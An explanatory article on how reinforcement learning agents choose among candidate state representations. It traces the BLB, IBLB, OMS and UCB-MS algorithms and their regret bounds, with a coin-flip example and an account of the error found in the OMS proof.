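# How Maillard, Munos, Ryabko and colleagues select state representations in reinforcement learning

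## The problem before 2011: learning to act without knowing the right state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program, called the agent, can learn from rewards how to act. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can. Most of the theory assumes that the agent knows the *state* of its surroundings, a summary of the past that holds everything relevant to what happens next. In chess against an opponent who plays by a fixed rule, the current position is a state because knowing the earlier moves would not help predict what comes next. A single photograph of a ball in flight leaves out where the ball is heading, so it is not a state.

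A robot with a camera is not given the state. Its designer can usually think of several plausible summaries of what the robot has observed, but often cannot tell in advance which will work. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Munos and Ryabko, 2011) gives the agent a finite list of candidate summaries, at least one of them adequate, and bounds the reward it loses by not knowing which ones are adequate.

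### Histories, representations and regret

The agent has one unbroken stream of experience, whereas many reinforcement learning experiments restart the task repeatedly, as a game restarts from its opening position. Without resets, the agent cannot escape the consequences of a bad action by starting over, or try two candidate summaries from the same starting point.

The *history* at step t consists of every observation, action and reward up to the latest observation. A *state representation*, written φ, is a function that maps each possible history to one of finitely many states. (The papers usually call φ a "model", although it contains no probabilities.) In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If the environment behaves as an MDP when the agent uses φ to define the states, then φ is a *Markov representation*. Several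 candidates may have this property. The complete history could also serve as the state, but it is useless for learning because no history occurs twice.

A policy assigns an action to each state. Write ρ* for the long-run reward per step of the best policy in the best Markov representation on the list. The *regret* after T steps compares this standard with the rewards r₁, r₂, … that the agent collected:

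Regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The average loss per step shrinks to zero if regret grows like √T or T^(2/3), but not if it grows in proportion to T, the number of steps. It shrinks faster with √T, which is 1,000 after a million steps, while T^(2/3) is 10,000.

How fast an agent can learn also depends on how long it takes to recover from a mistake. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by the *diameter* D. For each pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages. An agent that explores may land in a poor part of the MDP and need up to D steps on average to get back.

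Maillard, Munos and Ryabko had three kinds of application in mind. The first is feature selection, where the raw data might be video and the agent also has high-level features such as "there is a person present". Most features are redundant, but some combination of them describes the problem well. In the second, the next observation depends on the last k observations, and the agent knows only an upper limit on k. In the third, the environment has a continuous state, such as a position, which the designer can divide into cells in various ways. This third case fits the assumptions least well, because one of the divisions has to produce an exact MDP. The researchers presented their work as a first step towards removing that requirement.

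Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that testing each candidate for the Markov property and discarding those that fail may be very difficult or even impossible. A statistical test needs a workable alternative hypothesis, but "not Markov" covers every other way the future could depend on the past.

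### The coin-flip task

A small task adapted from Hutter's *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) illustrates these definitions. Each observation is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and the agent responds with 0 or 1. It earns a reward of 1 if its action equals the exclusive-or of the last two observations, and nothing otherwise. The exclusive-or is 0 when the two flips agree and 1 when they differ.

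Suppose the agent has two candidate representations. One of them, "last observation", has two states. Neither state includes the flip before last, which determines which action is right. Any action is therefore right half the time, so the agent averages a reward of 0.5 per step and its expected regret is T/2. The representation is not Markov, because the history contains the missing flip and so predicts the reward better than the state does. An agent that checked only the sequence of states would not detect this, because each state follows with probability one half, just as it would in an MDP.

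"Last two observations" has four states. The state and action now determine the reward, so the representation is Markov, and the best policy earns 1 per step. Because the agent cannot influence the coin, the diameter D is the longest average wait to get from one state to another. That is the wait for two equal flips after a flip of the other kind, as in going from 00 to 11, which takes 6 flips on average, so D = 6. "Last three observations" would also be Markov, with the same best reward, but it has eight states and a diameter of 14, so the agent would have more to learn without being able to earn more.

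### UCRL2: learning a single MDP

Now suppose the agent knows the right representation and lacks only the probabilities. UCRL2, an algorithm by Jaksch and colleagues, handles this case by *optimism*, which means the agent acts as if the most rewarding MDP consistent with its data were the true one. With S states, A actions and an accepted failure probability δ, UCRL2 works as follows.

1. For each state and action, the agent records the number of visits N, the average reward and the frequency of each next state.
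2. At step t it draws up a confidence set of plausible MDPs. The mean reward of a plausible MDP lies within √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N) of the observed average. Its transition probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most √(14S log(2At/δ) / N), summed over all next states. With high probability the true MDP is in the set.
3. From this set the agent picks an optimistic MDP, one whose best policy earns the highest average reward, to within 1/√t. The calculation moves as much probability as the confidence set allows towards the most valuable next state and takes it from the least valuable ones.
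4. The agent follows the resulting policy until, for some state and action, the visits since the last planning equal all the visits before it. Then it plans again.

The agent plans again only after a visit count has doubled, so planning becomes rare. In the coin-flip task with four states, it plans fewer than 160 times in the first million steps.

Optimism works because its errors are temporary. If the optimistic estimate is about right, the policy earns close to the best reward. If the estimate is too high, the agent earns less than expected, but its visits narrow the intervals that caused the error. The bound depends on the diameter D because the values that the optimistic calculation assigns to two states can differ by at most D. From the worse state, the agent could reach the better one in at most D steps on average, missing at most D rewards on the way. A mistake about the transition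 probabilities therefore reduces the reward by at most about D times its size. Adding up interval widths of order 1/√N over all visits gives a term of order √(SAT), and the transition intervals contribute a further factor of √S. Multiplying these by D gives DS√(AT).

In full, the regret of UCRL2 is at most 34DS√(AT log(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm there is an MDP with expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT). No method can therefore improve on growth with √T in general, though the two bounds leave a gap in D and S. Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues, in *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), needed a smaller error probability at each step. They widened the confidence intervals slightly and stated the bound as

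34DS√(AT log(2T³/δ)).

Because of its constants, the 2019 form of the bound falls below T only after about 77.5 million steps when D = 6, S = 4, A = 2 and δ = 0.05. Until then it is uninformative, since an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than T. The original form falls below T after about 27 million steps. The 2019 form takes about 333 million steps to fall below T/2, the loss from random guessing.

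The agent itself learns far sooner. After it has tried a wrong answer 50 to 100 times in a given state, the highest plausible reward for that answer drops below 1, and UCRL2 stops choosing it the next time it plans. With the original confidence intervals, the agent makes at most several hundred wrong guesses in the first 27 million steps. The theorem covers the worst MDP of a given size and diameter, and it is useful for showing how fast regret can grow. The regret bounds for choosing among representations build on this analysis and have similar constants.

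### Hutter's code-length criterion

UCRL2 needs the representation as an input. Hutter set out to find it automatically, in an approach he called feature reinforcement learning, and Ortner and colleagues credit him with introducing the setting. His idea comes from data compression: a good representation should give a short description of what happened. It receives the score

Cost(φ | history) = CL(states given actions) + CL(rewards given states and actions) + CL(φ),

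where CL stands for code length in bits. The last term penalises complicated representations, and one can drop it when all the candidates are simple.

For a sequence of n symbols from an alphabet of m, the code length is nH + ((m − 1)/2) log n. H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, the average number of bits per symbol, and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the frequencies themselves. Hutter applies this formula separately to the states that follow each pair of state and action, and then to the rewards. If all histories are lumped into one state, the state sequence takes no bits to encode, but any pattern in the rewards is hidden. Very fine states make the rewards predictable but lengthen the state code. The representation with the shortest total code should keep what is relevant to reward and drop the rest.

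In Hutter's example, the observations are coin flips, there is only one action, and the reward is a number from 0 to 3 that encodes the last two flips. After 1,000 steps, his formulas give about 2,015 bits for a representation that ignores the observations, 2,036 for one that keeps the last observation, and 1,096 for one that keeps the last two. The last of these is the right representation, and it needs far fewer bits than the others. To search a larger space, the algorithm splits or merges states at random, keeps changes that reduce the number of bits, and occasionally accepts one that increases it. The agent then plans in the estimated MDP, to which Hutter adds a fictitious high-reward state so that the agent explores.

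The criterion can select a poor representation in the coin-flip task with the exclusive-or reward. After 1,000 steps of random guessing, and leaving out the penalty for φ, "last observation" needs about 2,044 bits and "last two observations" about 1,131, so the criterion still ranks these two correctly. But a representation with a single state needs only about 1,009. It uses 1,000 bits to encode rewards that it cannot predict, but avoids the 1,000 bits needed to encode the coin flips as states. If it were on the list of candidates, the criterion would select it, even though it earns only 0.5 a step.

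Hutter wrote that coding the states probably penalises large state spaces too heavily. He proposed a second criterion that averages over state sequences and codes only the rewards, but left open whether it was the right one. In this task it also selects the single state, because without the observations the rewards look like fair coin flips under any representation.

Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter continued this work in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2011), extending the cost function and using standard methods to solve the resulting MDP. Neither paper bounds the regret, so neither shows how much reward the agent loses while it searches, or what happens if the representation with the lowest cost is a bad one.

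### Ryabko and Hutter's countable list of environments

An earlier line of work did come with a guarantee, but its candidates were complete environments. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) gave the agent a countable list of environments, one of them true. Each one specifies the probability of every observation and reward after every possible history and action. None has to be an MDP, and the future may depend on the whole past.

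An agent can't be sure of learning to act well if one early mistake can do permanent damage, so they required environments in which it can recover. Suppose an agent acts badly for k steps and then finds out which environment it is in. In a *value-stable* environment, it can catch up with an agent that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. The probability of falling further behind must shrink at a rate that does not depend on the past. MDPs in which the agent can always return to every state meet this condition. A row of slot machines may not meet it if the agent moves along the row one machine at a time, only the first machine is good, and going back takes as many steps as moving away did.

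They proved that for any countable list of value-stable environments, there is a single policy whose average reward converges to the best possible, whichever environment on the list is the true one. Their agent keeps a working hypothesis about which environment is true and acts on it. From time to time it tests a rival hypothesis under which it could earn a higher reward, acting optimally for that rival and checking whether it gets the reward. It drops an environment once the data have become too improbable under it compared with a weighted mixture of the whole list.

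The list has to be countable because an uncountable one could include every infinite sequence of bits, and any policy for predicting the next bit would err at every step on at least one of them. But a countable list cannot contain all MDPs with a given set of states, since probabilities vary continuously, so the theorem does not cover even the problem that UCRL2 solves. In the coin-flip task, the list would have to include an entry with the exact bias of the coin and the exact reward rule. The guarantee also concerns only the limit, so a policy could waste its first billion steps and still satisfy it.

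In 2010, there was still no finite-time bound for an agent that knows neither the right representation nor the probabilities that go with it. Maillard, Munos and Ryabko provided one. They replaced the fully specified environments with a finite set of representations, left all probabilities unknown, and assumed nothing about the non-Markov candidates. In *Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues describe this work as the first finite-time analysis of this setting that they know of.

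Choosing a representation resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines. Each representation corresponds to one machine. A gambler can switch machines after every pull and still learn the average payout of each, but the agent has to follow a policy for many steps in a row before it can estimate its average reward, and it may be using a wrong representation during those steps. The 2011 algorithm, BLB, keeps the resulting regret to order T^(2/3).

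## 2011 to early 2013: selecting by guaranteed reward, from finite to infinite sets

Maillard and colleagues presented BLB (Best Lower Bound) at the NIPS conference in 2011. BLB treats every candidate representation as if it were Markov and uses the rewards to identify the ones that are not good enough. It chooses which representation to run UCRL2 on and for how long, while UCRL2 does all the learning within that representation.

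### How BLB works

BLB divides time into stages. Stage i lasts 2^i steps, and the agent starts afresh in each stage.

1. *Exploration.* The agent sets aside 2^(2i/3) steps and divides them equally among the |Φ| candidates, so each gets n = 2^(2i/3)/|Φ| steps. It runs UCRL2 with each candidate φ in turn and records the average reward μ(φ).
2. *Scoring.* Each candidate receives the score μ(φ) − 2B(φ), where B(φ) = 34 f(t) S_φ √(A log(n/δᵢ)/n). Here S_φ is the number of states of φ, f(t) is a guess at the diameter that grows with time, and δᵢ is a small error probability of about 2δ/4^i.
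3. *Exploitation.* For the rest of the stage, the agent runs UCRL2 with the highest-scoring candidate.
4. *Testing.* Once this run has lasted n steps, the agent checks at every step whether its average reward is still at least μ(φ) − 2B(φ). If not, it drops the candidate until the end of the stage and turns to the one with the next highest score. If it has dropped them all, it puts them all back.

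B(φ) is UCRL2's regret bound divided by the number of steps, with the guess f(t) in place of the diameter D. The score is therefore a cautious estimate of the reward the agent can get with a candidate representation. The agent is optimistic within a representation, as UCRL2 requires, but chooses between representations pessimistically.

### Where T^(2/3) comes from

Suppose the guess f(t) has reached D, and let φ* be the best Markov representation. With high probability, UCRL2 using φ* earns an average reward within B(φ*) of the optimal reward ρ*, both during exploration and afterwards. The two averages then differ by at most 2B(φ*), so φ* passes every test. Once the agent selects φ*, it keeps using it until the stage ends, so it does not try candidates with lower scores in that stage.

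The candidates that come before φ* may be wrong, but each has a score at least as high as that of φ*. While such a candidate passes its test, the agent earns at least the candidate's score on average, and therefore at least μ(φ*) − 2B(φ*). Since μ(φ*) is within B(φ*) of ρ*, the agent loses at most 3B(φ*) per step. It may also earn nothing during the first n steps of a run, before the test begins, but over all candidates this loses at most as much reward as a second exploration phase.

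The length of the exploration phase balances the losses from exploration and exploitation. If the agent explores for e steps in a stage of τ steps, it loses at most about e rewards by exploring. The error in its estimates shrinks like √(|Φ|/e), so it can lose about τ√(|Φ|/e) during exploitation. The larger of the two losses grows like τ^(3/4) if e is either τ^(1/2), where exploitation loses more, or τ^(3/4), where exploration does. With e = τ^(2/3), both losses grow like τ^(2/3). Because the stages double in length, the sum of the τ^(2/3) terms over all stages is less than three times the term for the last stage.

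Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

f(T) S√(A|Φ|) T^(2/3) + DS√(AT) + c(f, D),

where S and D belong to φ*. The middle term is the cost of learning with UCRL2 in the right representation. The agent pays the other two because it knows neither which representation is right nor what its diameter is.

### Testing rewards instead of the Markov property

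The agent never finds out which representation is Markov. A statistical test can reject a true hypothesis (a type I error) or accept a false one (a type II error). Without a workable alternative hypothesis, there is no way to bound the type II error.

*A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes* (Ryabko, 2009) gives a test of whether a sequence of symbols, which an observer watches without influencing, comes from a Markov source of order at most k, meaning that the next symbol depends only on the last k. The alternative is that the source is not Markov of order at most k but is still stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that its probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic means that frequencies in one long sequence converge to those probabilities. The type I error stays below any chosen level at every sample size, and the test makes only finitely many type II errors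 as the sample grows.

Even with this test, no sample size keeps both errors small for every source. This follows from a second theorem in Ryabko's paper, because a source that is not Markov of order k can be arbitrarily close to one that is. An agent that acts faces a further difficulty, which Ryabko (2011) pointed out in *Learnability in Problems of Sequential Inference*. The environment's responses may depend on the agent's actions, so they are not stationary while the agent is exploring.

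BLB avoids the problem because accepting a wrong representation does no harm as long as it earns as much as the right one would. The proof only has to show that the right representation passes the test. Ortner and colleagues noted in 2019 that a wrong representation with high rewards might be, for example, a good approximation of a Markov one. A statistical test with enough data would reject it, which could leave the agent worse off.

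### Hallak, Di-Castro and Mannor: identifying the correct representation

Hallak, Di-Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Model Selection in Markovian Processes*, do want to identify the correct candidate. They consider a different setting, in which a company has a fixed record of past data, such as its mailings to donors and the donations that followed, and an expert proposes several ways of grouping the observations into states. They call a selection method *weakly consistent* if its probability of choosing a wrong candidate goes to zero as the record grows. They assume that one candidate is correct, that a constant policy generated the data, that every state and action keeps recurring, and that each observation can come from only one state.

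They first showed that standard methods based on likelihood can fail. In their example, a process with three states moves at each step to one of the other two with equal probability. The reward is 0 in one state and 1 in the others. Under the correct representation, a record of T steps has probability 0.5^T. A representation with a single state assigns a probability only to the rewards, and that probability is about 0.53^T. The single-state representation's advantage grows exponentially with T, so a penalty on extra parameters can't reverse the choice if it grows more slowly than T. Hutter's code-length criterion fails for the same reason in the coin-flip task.

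Hallak and colleagues' own method compares transitions and rewards directly. If one candidate splits a state of another into several states with the same transition frequencies and average rewards, to within a tolerance, the split is redundant. The method picks the finest candidate without redundant splits. The tolerance has to shrink to zero, but more slowly than 1/√T, so that chance differences do not count as real ones. They proved that the method is weakly consistent when each candidate refines the one before, and extended it to candidates without that structure.

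Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko (2014), in *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replied that identifying the true model is "subordinate" to minimising regret, which requires learning good behaviour quickly. Experiments by Hallak and colleagues give this reply some support. In a simulated MDP with 20 states, a smaller, incorrect representation sometimes performed better when data were scarce. On real data from a charity's mailings, finer representations improved the policy up to a point, but beyond that the policy's value on fresh data fell because each state had too few observations. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, similarly objected that results about unlimited data offer little guidance on this trade-off.

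The reply is convincing for an agent that can act and observe its rewards. An analyst with a fixed dataset cannot run BLB's test, which requires following each candidate's policy and collecting the rewards. The analyst has to judge the candidates by how well they describe the data, so it matters whether the method would eventually find the right one.

### The price of guessing the diameter

UCRL2 runs without knowing the diameter, but BLB needs a guess at it to compute its penalty. If the guess is too small, the right representation may fail the test, and the proof gives no guarantee for that stage. Maillard and colleagues therefore let the guess grow without limit, so that it eventually exceeds any finite diameter. For the stages before that, they assume that the agent earns no reward.

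With f(t) = log₂ t + 1, the guess reaches D after at most about 2^D steps, and the additive term c(f, D) is at most 2^D. This bound is 64 for the coin-flip task, where D = 6, but about 10^12 for D = 40. The term does not grow with T, so it does not change the order T^(2/3). But Maillard and colleagues acknowledged in their 2013 paper that when the term is large, that order may describe the regret only for very large T.

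A faster-growing guess shortens the wait but raises the penalty in every later stage. If f(t) = t^ε, the guess reaches D after D^(1/ε) steps, and the main term grows like T^(2/3+ε). With ε = 0.1, the wait for D = 40 is about 10^16 steps, longer than with the logarithm, and the power is the better choice only for diameters above 58. Estimating the diameter from data would be better, but in 2011 the researchers saw only how to bound it from below and left the problem open.

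### Stage 20 of the coin-flip task

In the coin-flip task, the constants in the penalty cause more trouble than the additive term. Suppose the two candidates are "last observation", which is wrong and has two states, and "last two observations", which is right and has four. Let δ = 0.05 and f(t) = log₂ t + 1. Stage 20 lasts 1,048,576 steps, of which BLB spends 10,321 on exploration, or about 5,160 on each candidate.

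The guess at the diameter has now reached 21, and δᵢ is about 9 × 10^(−14). The penalty 2B is then about 699 for the right representation and 349 for the wrong one, and the average reward is at most 1. Even if the right representation averaged 1 in exploration, it would score −698. The wrong one averages about 0.5 and scores −349, so BLB selects it. The test cannot correct the mistake, because the average reward would have to fall below −349 and rewards are never negative. The agent guesses at random for the remaining 1,038,000 steps and loses about 519,000 rewards.

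Later stages give the same result for a very long time. The penalty is proportional to the number of states, so it is always twice as large for the right representation. BLB ranks the right one higher only when the penalties differ by less than 0.5, the difference in average reward. With these settings, that first happens in stage 55, after about 3.6 × 10^16 steps. Even if the agent knew that D = 6 and used it instead of the guess, this would not happen until stage 45, after about 3.5 × 10^13 steps.

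None of this contradicts the theorem, because its bound is too loose to rule out losing half a reward per step for that long. The bound holds for every finite T, but in practice it is informative only when T is very large. Anyone who wanted to use BLB would have to shrink the penalties by a large factor, and the proof would then no longer apply.

### IBLB: infinitely many candidates and no guessed diameter

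BLB also needs a finite list. A designer who thinks the last few observations are enough has to set an upper limit on how many, and the guarantee fails if the limit is too low. Nguyen and colleagues removed this restriction with IBLB (Infinite Best Lower Bound), which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2013. IBLB takes an infinite list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and adds candidates gradually. Episode k lasts 2^k steps and uses the first k² candidates, so there are 100 in episode 10 and 400 in episode 20.

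Like BLB, IBLB begins each episode by exploring all current candidates equally, then exploits the one with the highest penalised reward. But IBLB updates the scores during exploitation, whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. A candidate's penalty therefore shrinks as the agent uses it, and a candidate that fails the test can return after the next update.

IBLB's larger change is to replace the guessed diameter with the *value span*, the gap between the highest and lowest state values in the optimistic MDP, which the agent already computes when it plans. As in UCRL2, the span for a Markov representation is at most D with high probability. This was known in 2011, but it seemed to give only a lower bound on D. Nguyen and colleagues saw that the analysis of UCRL2 still holds with the span in place of D, so the agent needs no upper bound on D. A wrong representation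 may have a misleadingly small span and hence a high score, but the agent must still earn the rewards for the representation to pass the test.

The printed penalty needs a small correction. A representation with only one state has a span of zero, so its penalty is also zero. Its average reward still fluctuates by chance, so it could fail the test even if it is Markov. Replacing any span below 1 with 1 would fix this and would not affect the bound for representations with two or more states, since their diameter is at least 1.

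Theorem 1 of Nguyen and colleagues compares the agent with the best policy for any Markov representation φⱼ on the list, with diameter Dⱼ, Sⱼ states and optimal average reward ρⱼ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

43(1 + √log(1/δ)) Dⱼ Sⱼ √A (log(T + 1))^(4/3) T^(2/3) + 27(log(T + 1))² ρⱼ + 2^⌊√j⌋ ρⱼ.

The bound no longer has a term exponential in the diameter, but its last term is exponential in the square root of the candidate's position j. The agent cannot use φⱼ before it enters the list, and the theorem assumes that all reward up to then is lost. Candidate 100 enters in episode 10, so this loss is at most 2^10 = 1,024. (The proof leads to √j rounded up, which makes no difference for j = 100 but roughly doubles the loss for j = 101.) Candidate 10,000 enters in episode 100, and the loss could be 2^100, or about 10^30.

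Admitting candidates faster shortens the wait for each one but increases the main term of the regret. If the number of candidates grows like T^β for some β below 2/3, the wait for φⱼ is about j^(1/β) steps and the regret is of order T^(2/3+β/2). For β = 1/3, the wait for candidate 10,000 would be about 10^12 steps, and the regret would grow like T^(5/6).

The constants are again large. In each of the first twenty episodes, the prescribed exploration phase is longer than the episode, so the agent does no exploitation for about the first two million steps. For the right representation in the coin-flip task, the bound falls below T only after more than 10^17 steps.

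### Which candidates to try first

Because regret depends so heavily on position, Nguyen and colleagues considered two ways of supplying candidates. In the first, a random source generates them, each Markov with probability at least α. The chance that none of the first m is Markov is at most (1 − α)^m. In Lemma 1, they conclude that a Markov representation appears by episode 2√m with probability at least 1 − δ, where m = log δ / log(1 − α).

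With δ = 0.05, if one representation in ten is Markov, 29 draws are enough, and the agent has made them by episode 6, after 62 steps. If one in a hundred is Markov, the agent needs 299 draws, which it reaches by episode 18, after about 262,000 steps. If one in a thousand is Markov, it needs 2,995 draws, which it reaches by episode 55, after about 3.6 × 10^16 steps. The method therefore depends on a source in which Markov representations are fairly common.

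The second approach favours candidates with short descriptions. Each φ has a code of CL(φ) bits, and no code is the beginning of another. The agent draws candidates without replacement, choosing φ first with probability 2^(−CL(φ))/η, where η is the sum of 2^(−CL) over the whole list. Removing a candidate can only raise the chances of those that remain, so Lemma 2 gives the same bound as Lemma 1 with this probability in place of α. The code lengths affect only the order in which the agent tries the candidates, which it then judges by their rewards. Hutter had used code lengths to decide which representation is best.

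The agent needs the value of η to draw with these probabilities, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that it is given. For a simple list, η is easy to compute. If "last k observations" has a code of k bits for every k from 1 upwards, then η = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. For a richer language of descriptions, the infinite sum may have no convenient formula.

Listing the candidates from shortest code to longest, where possible, would avoid the problem. At most 2^L candidates can have codes of L bits or fewer, so one with a 10-bit code is among the first 1,024 and enters by episode 32, after about 4 billion steps. With random draws and η = 1, the agent would have a 0.95 probability of having drawn it only by episode 56, after about 7 × 10^16 steps. Even with the ordered list, a candidate needs a very short code to enter within a reasonable time. Nguyen and colleagues left open how to bound the waiting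 time in terms of the MDP itself.

In each episode, IBLB still explores every current candidate for the same number of steps, even those that did badly in all earlier episodes. This uniform exploration keeps the regret at order T^(2/3), whereas UCRL2 achieves order √T when it is given the representation.

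## 2013 to 2019: the square-root bound, the error in its proof and the repair

In 2013 Maillard and colleagues presented OMS (Optimistic Model Selection), an algorithm without uniform exploration, at ICML. The agent uses a candidate representation only while it looks like the best one. They published a regret bound of order √T, but in 2018 other researchers found a mistake in the proof. In 2019 a different algorithm, UCB-MS, achieved a regret bound of the same order, provided the agent knows an upper limit on the diameter.

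### OMS: optimism within and across representations

OMS divides time into episodes, and each episode into runs. Run j of an episode lasts at most L = 2^j steps.

1. At the start of a run, the agent computes an optimistic MDP for every candidate φ, as in UCRL2. Write ρ⁺(φ) for the best average reward in that MDP.
2. The agent picks the candidate with the highest value of ρ⁺(φ) − pen(φ), where pen(φ) is a penalty for complexity.
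3. It follows the optimistic policy for that candidate. After ℓ steps it should have collected about ℓρ⁺(φ). If it has fallen short by more than an allowance, which grows roughly like √ℓ, it eliminates the candidate and the episode ends. Once it has eliminated every candidate, it restores them all.
4. The episode also ends when the visits to some state-action pair have doubled. If the run reaches L steps first, the agent starts another run in the same episode with twice the maximum length.

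The penalty is

pen(φ) = (c · span(φ) + c′)/√L + span(φ)/L,

where span(φ) is the value span of the optimistic MDP. Up to logarithms, c is of order S_φ√A and c′ of order √(S_φA). These are the same quantities as in the allowance, and L × pen(φ) is the most that the agent can fall short in a full run without failing the test. The agent therefore deducts in advance what it could lose by relying on a candidate. A representation with many states or a large span has to offer a higher optimistic reward to be worth choosing. The penalty per step depends on how long the run will last, which is why OMS sets a maximum length.

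If no candidate has more than B states, the published bound is of order

D · A · B^(3/2) · √(|Φ|T)

up to logarithms, where D is the diameter of the best Markov representation. No algorithm could improve on the growth with √T, because the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues already applies to a list with a single Markov representation. Because the penalty uses the span, OMS also does without a guess at the diameter and the exponential term that this guess cost BLB.

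### The mistake in the proof

OMS takes its penalty and its runs from REGAL.D, an algorithm for a single MDP that Bartlett and Tewari (2009) introduced in *REGAL*. They wanted a regret bound that depends on the span of the true MDP's optimal values instead of its diameter D. The span can be finite even if some states cannot be reached and D is infinite. The agent chooses the plausible MDP with the highest average reward minus C times its span. The best value of C depends on how long the agent will follow the resulting policy, which is not known in advance. REGAL.D therefore sets C = c/√L for a guessed length L = 2^j, and doubles L if the policy is still running after L steps.

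Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) explained the mistake in an appendix to *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*. If the policy runs for ℓ steps, the proof needs the quantity

span × (c√ℓ − Cℓ)

to be at most zero. It is exactly zero when ℓ = L. Bartlett and Tewari used one symbol for both lengths and in effect replaced ℓ with L throughout. This is safe in the first term, where it can only raise the bound. In the second term it increases what is subtracted, so the result is no longer an upper bound. When a run stops early the quantity is positive, and at ℓ = L/4 it equals span × c√L/4.

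Fruit and colleagues pointed to the same step in equations (17) and (18) of the OMS paper. The OMS proof combines two facts about a run of ℓ steps with a chosen candidate φ. Because φ passed the test, the agent fell short of ℓρ⁺(φ) by at most L × pen(φ), apart from the final step. Because the agent preferred φ to the best Markov representation φ*, the difference ρ* − ρ⁺(φ) is at most pen(φ*) − pen(φ), plus a small planning error. Multiplying the second inequality by ℓ and adding the first gives

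regret of the run ≤ ℓ × pen(φ*) + (L − ℓ) × pen(φ) + small terms.

The published proof has L × pen(φ*) in place of the first term and omits the second. The penalty for φ cancels its allowance only if the run lasts all L steps.

Suppose the best average reward is 0.5 and φ* has a penalty of 0.05. The agent chooses a wrong representation with an optimistic reward of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.3. Over a full run, the test lets the agent fall short of the optimistic reward by about 0.3 per step, so it must earn at least 0.45 per step to pass. After a quarter of the run, the total shortfall allowed is still about half as large, or 0.6 per step. The agent can then pass while earning only 0.15 per step, which is 0.35 below the best average reward. The published inequality would limit this loss to about 0.2 per step.

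Only the last run of an episode can stop early, but its maximum length slightly exceeds the combined maximum of the earlier runs, so the omitted term may be large. The term is harmless if φ is Markov, because φ's diameter then limits its span and the penalty shrinks like 1/√L, but the span of a wrong representation has no such limit. The term is also harmless if the best average reward is 1, as in the coin-flip task, and the agent caps its optimistic rewards at 1. No candidate can then have a higher optimistic reward than φ*, so the agent never picks one with a noticeably larger penalty.

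Fruit and colleagues tried to repair the proof for REGAL.D and failed. They needed a lower limit on how long a run lasts, and the only certain one was far too small. Changing the rule for ending episodes could create so many episodes that their number would dominate the bound. Ortner and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the mistake invalidates the OMS bound. Three of the five had described the mistake, and the other two had helped write the OMS paper. The mistake also affects the results for OAMS, the 2014 algorithm for approximate representations. The abstract by Maillard and colleagues on the ICML proceedings page still gives the √T bound, with no correction notice.

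A different argument might still establish the √T bound for OMS, since neither group gave an example in which its regret grows faster. For a single MDP, Boone and Zhang used another method to achieve what REGAL.D had aimed at. In *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024), they proved a bound of order √(span × SAT) for an efficient algorithm. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) points out that this bound holds only if the agent knows the span or T is at least the fifth power of the span.

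### UCB-MS: a test without a penalty

UCB-MS, the algorithm that Ortner and colleagues proposed, has neither the penalty nor the runs. Its basic version requires a number D̄ that is at least the diameter D of a Markov representation on the list. At the start of each episode the agent picks the candidate with the highest optimistic reward ρ⁺(φ), and it follows that candidate's policy until the visits to some state-action pair have doubled. It eliminates the candidate early if, after ℓ steps of the episode, it has fallen short of ℓρ⁺(φ) by more than

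Γ = (2D̄√(14 S_φ log(4At³/δ)) + 2) × Σ v/√N + 4D̄√(ℓ log(16t²ℓ/δ)) + D̄.

The episode began at step t. The sum runs over all state-action pairs, where v is the number of visits to a pair during the episode and N is the number before it. Γ is UCRL2's regret bound for a single episode, with D̄ in place of the diameter.

The test is needed when a wrong representation makes an action look better than it is. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 only if the agent took the other action just before. While the agent alternates, the action's average reward is 1 under a representation that ignores the previous action. If the agent then repeats the action, it gets no reward, and the test detects the shortfall if the repetition continues for long enough.

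Let S_max be the number of states in the largest candidate and S_Σ the total over all candidates. Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

D̄ √(S_max S_Σ A T),

up to a logarithmic factor. The proof is short. With high probability the Markov representation φ° passes every test, because Γ is a valid regret bound for it. It therefore stays on the list, and its optimistic reward is at least ρ*. The chosen candidate's optimistic reward is at least as high as that of φ°, so falling short of ρ* by some amount means falling short of ρ⁺(φ) by at least as much. The regret of an episode is thus at most Γ + 1, whenever the episode stops. Since there is no penalty to cancel, the mistake in the OMS proof cannot occur.

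The last step sums over the episodes. The terms v/√N total at most (√2 + 1)√(S_ΣAT). Each episode ends with an elimination or a doubling, so there are at most about |Φ| + S_ΣA log T episodes. This bounds the total contribution of the terms in √ℓ, and the theorem follows.

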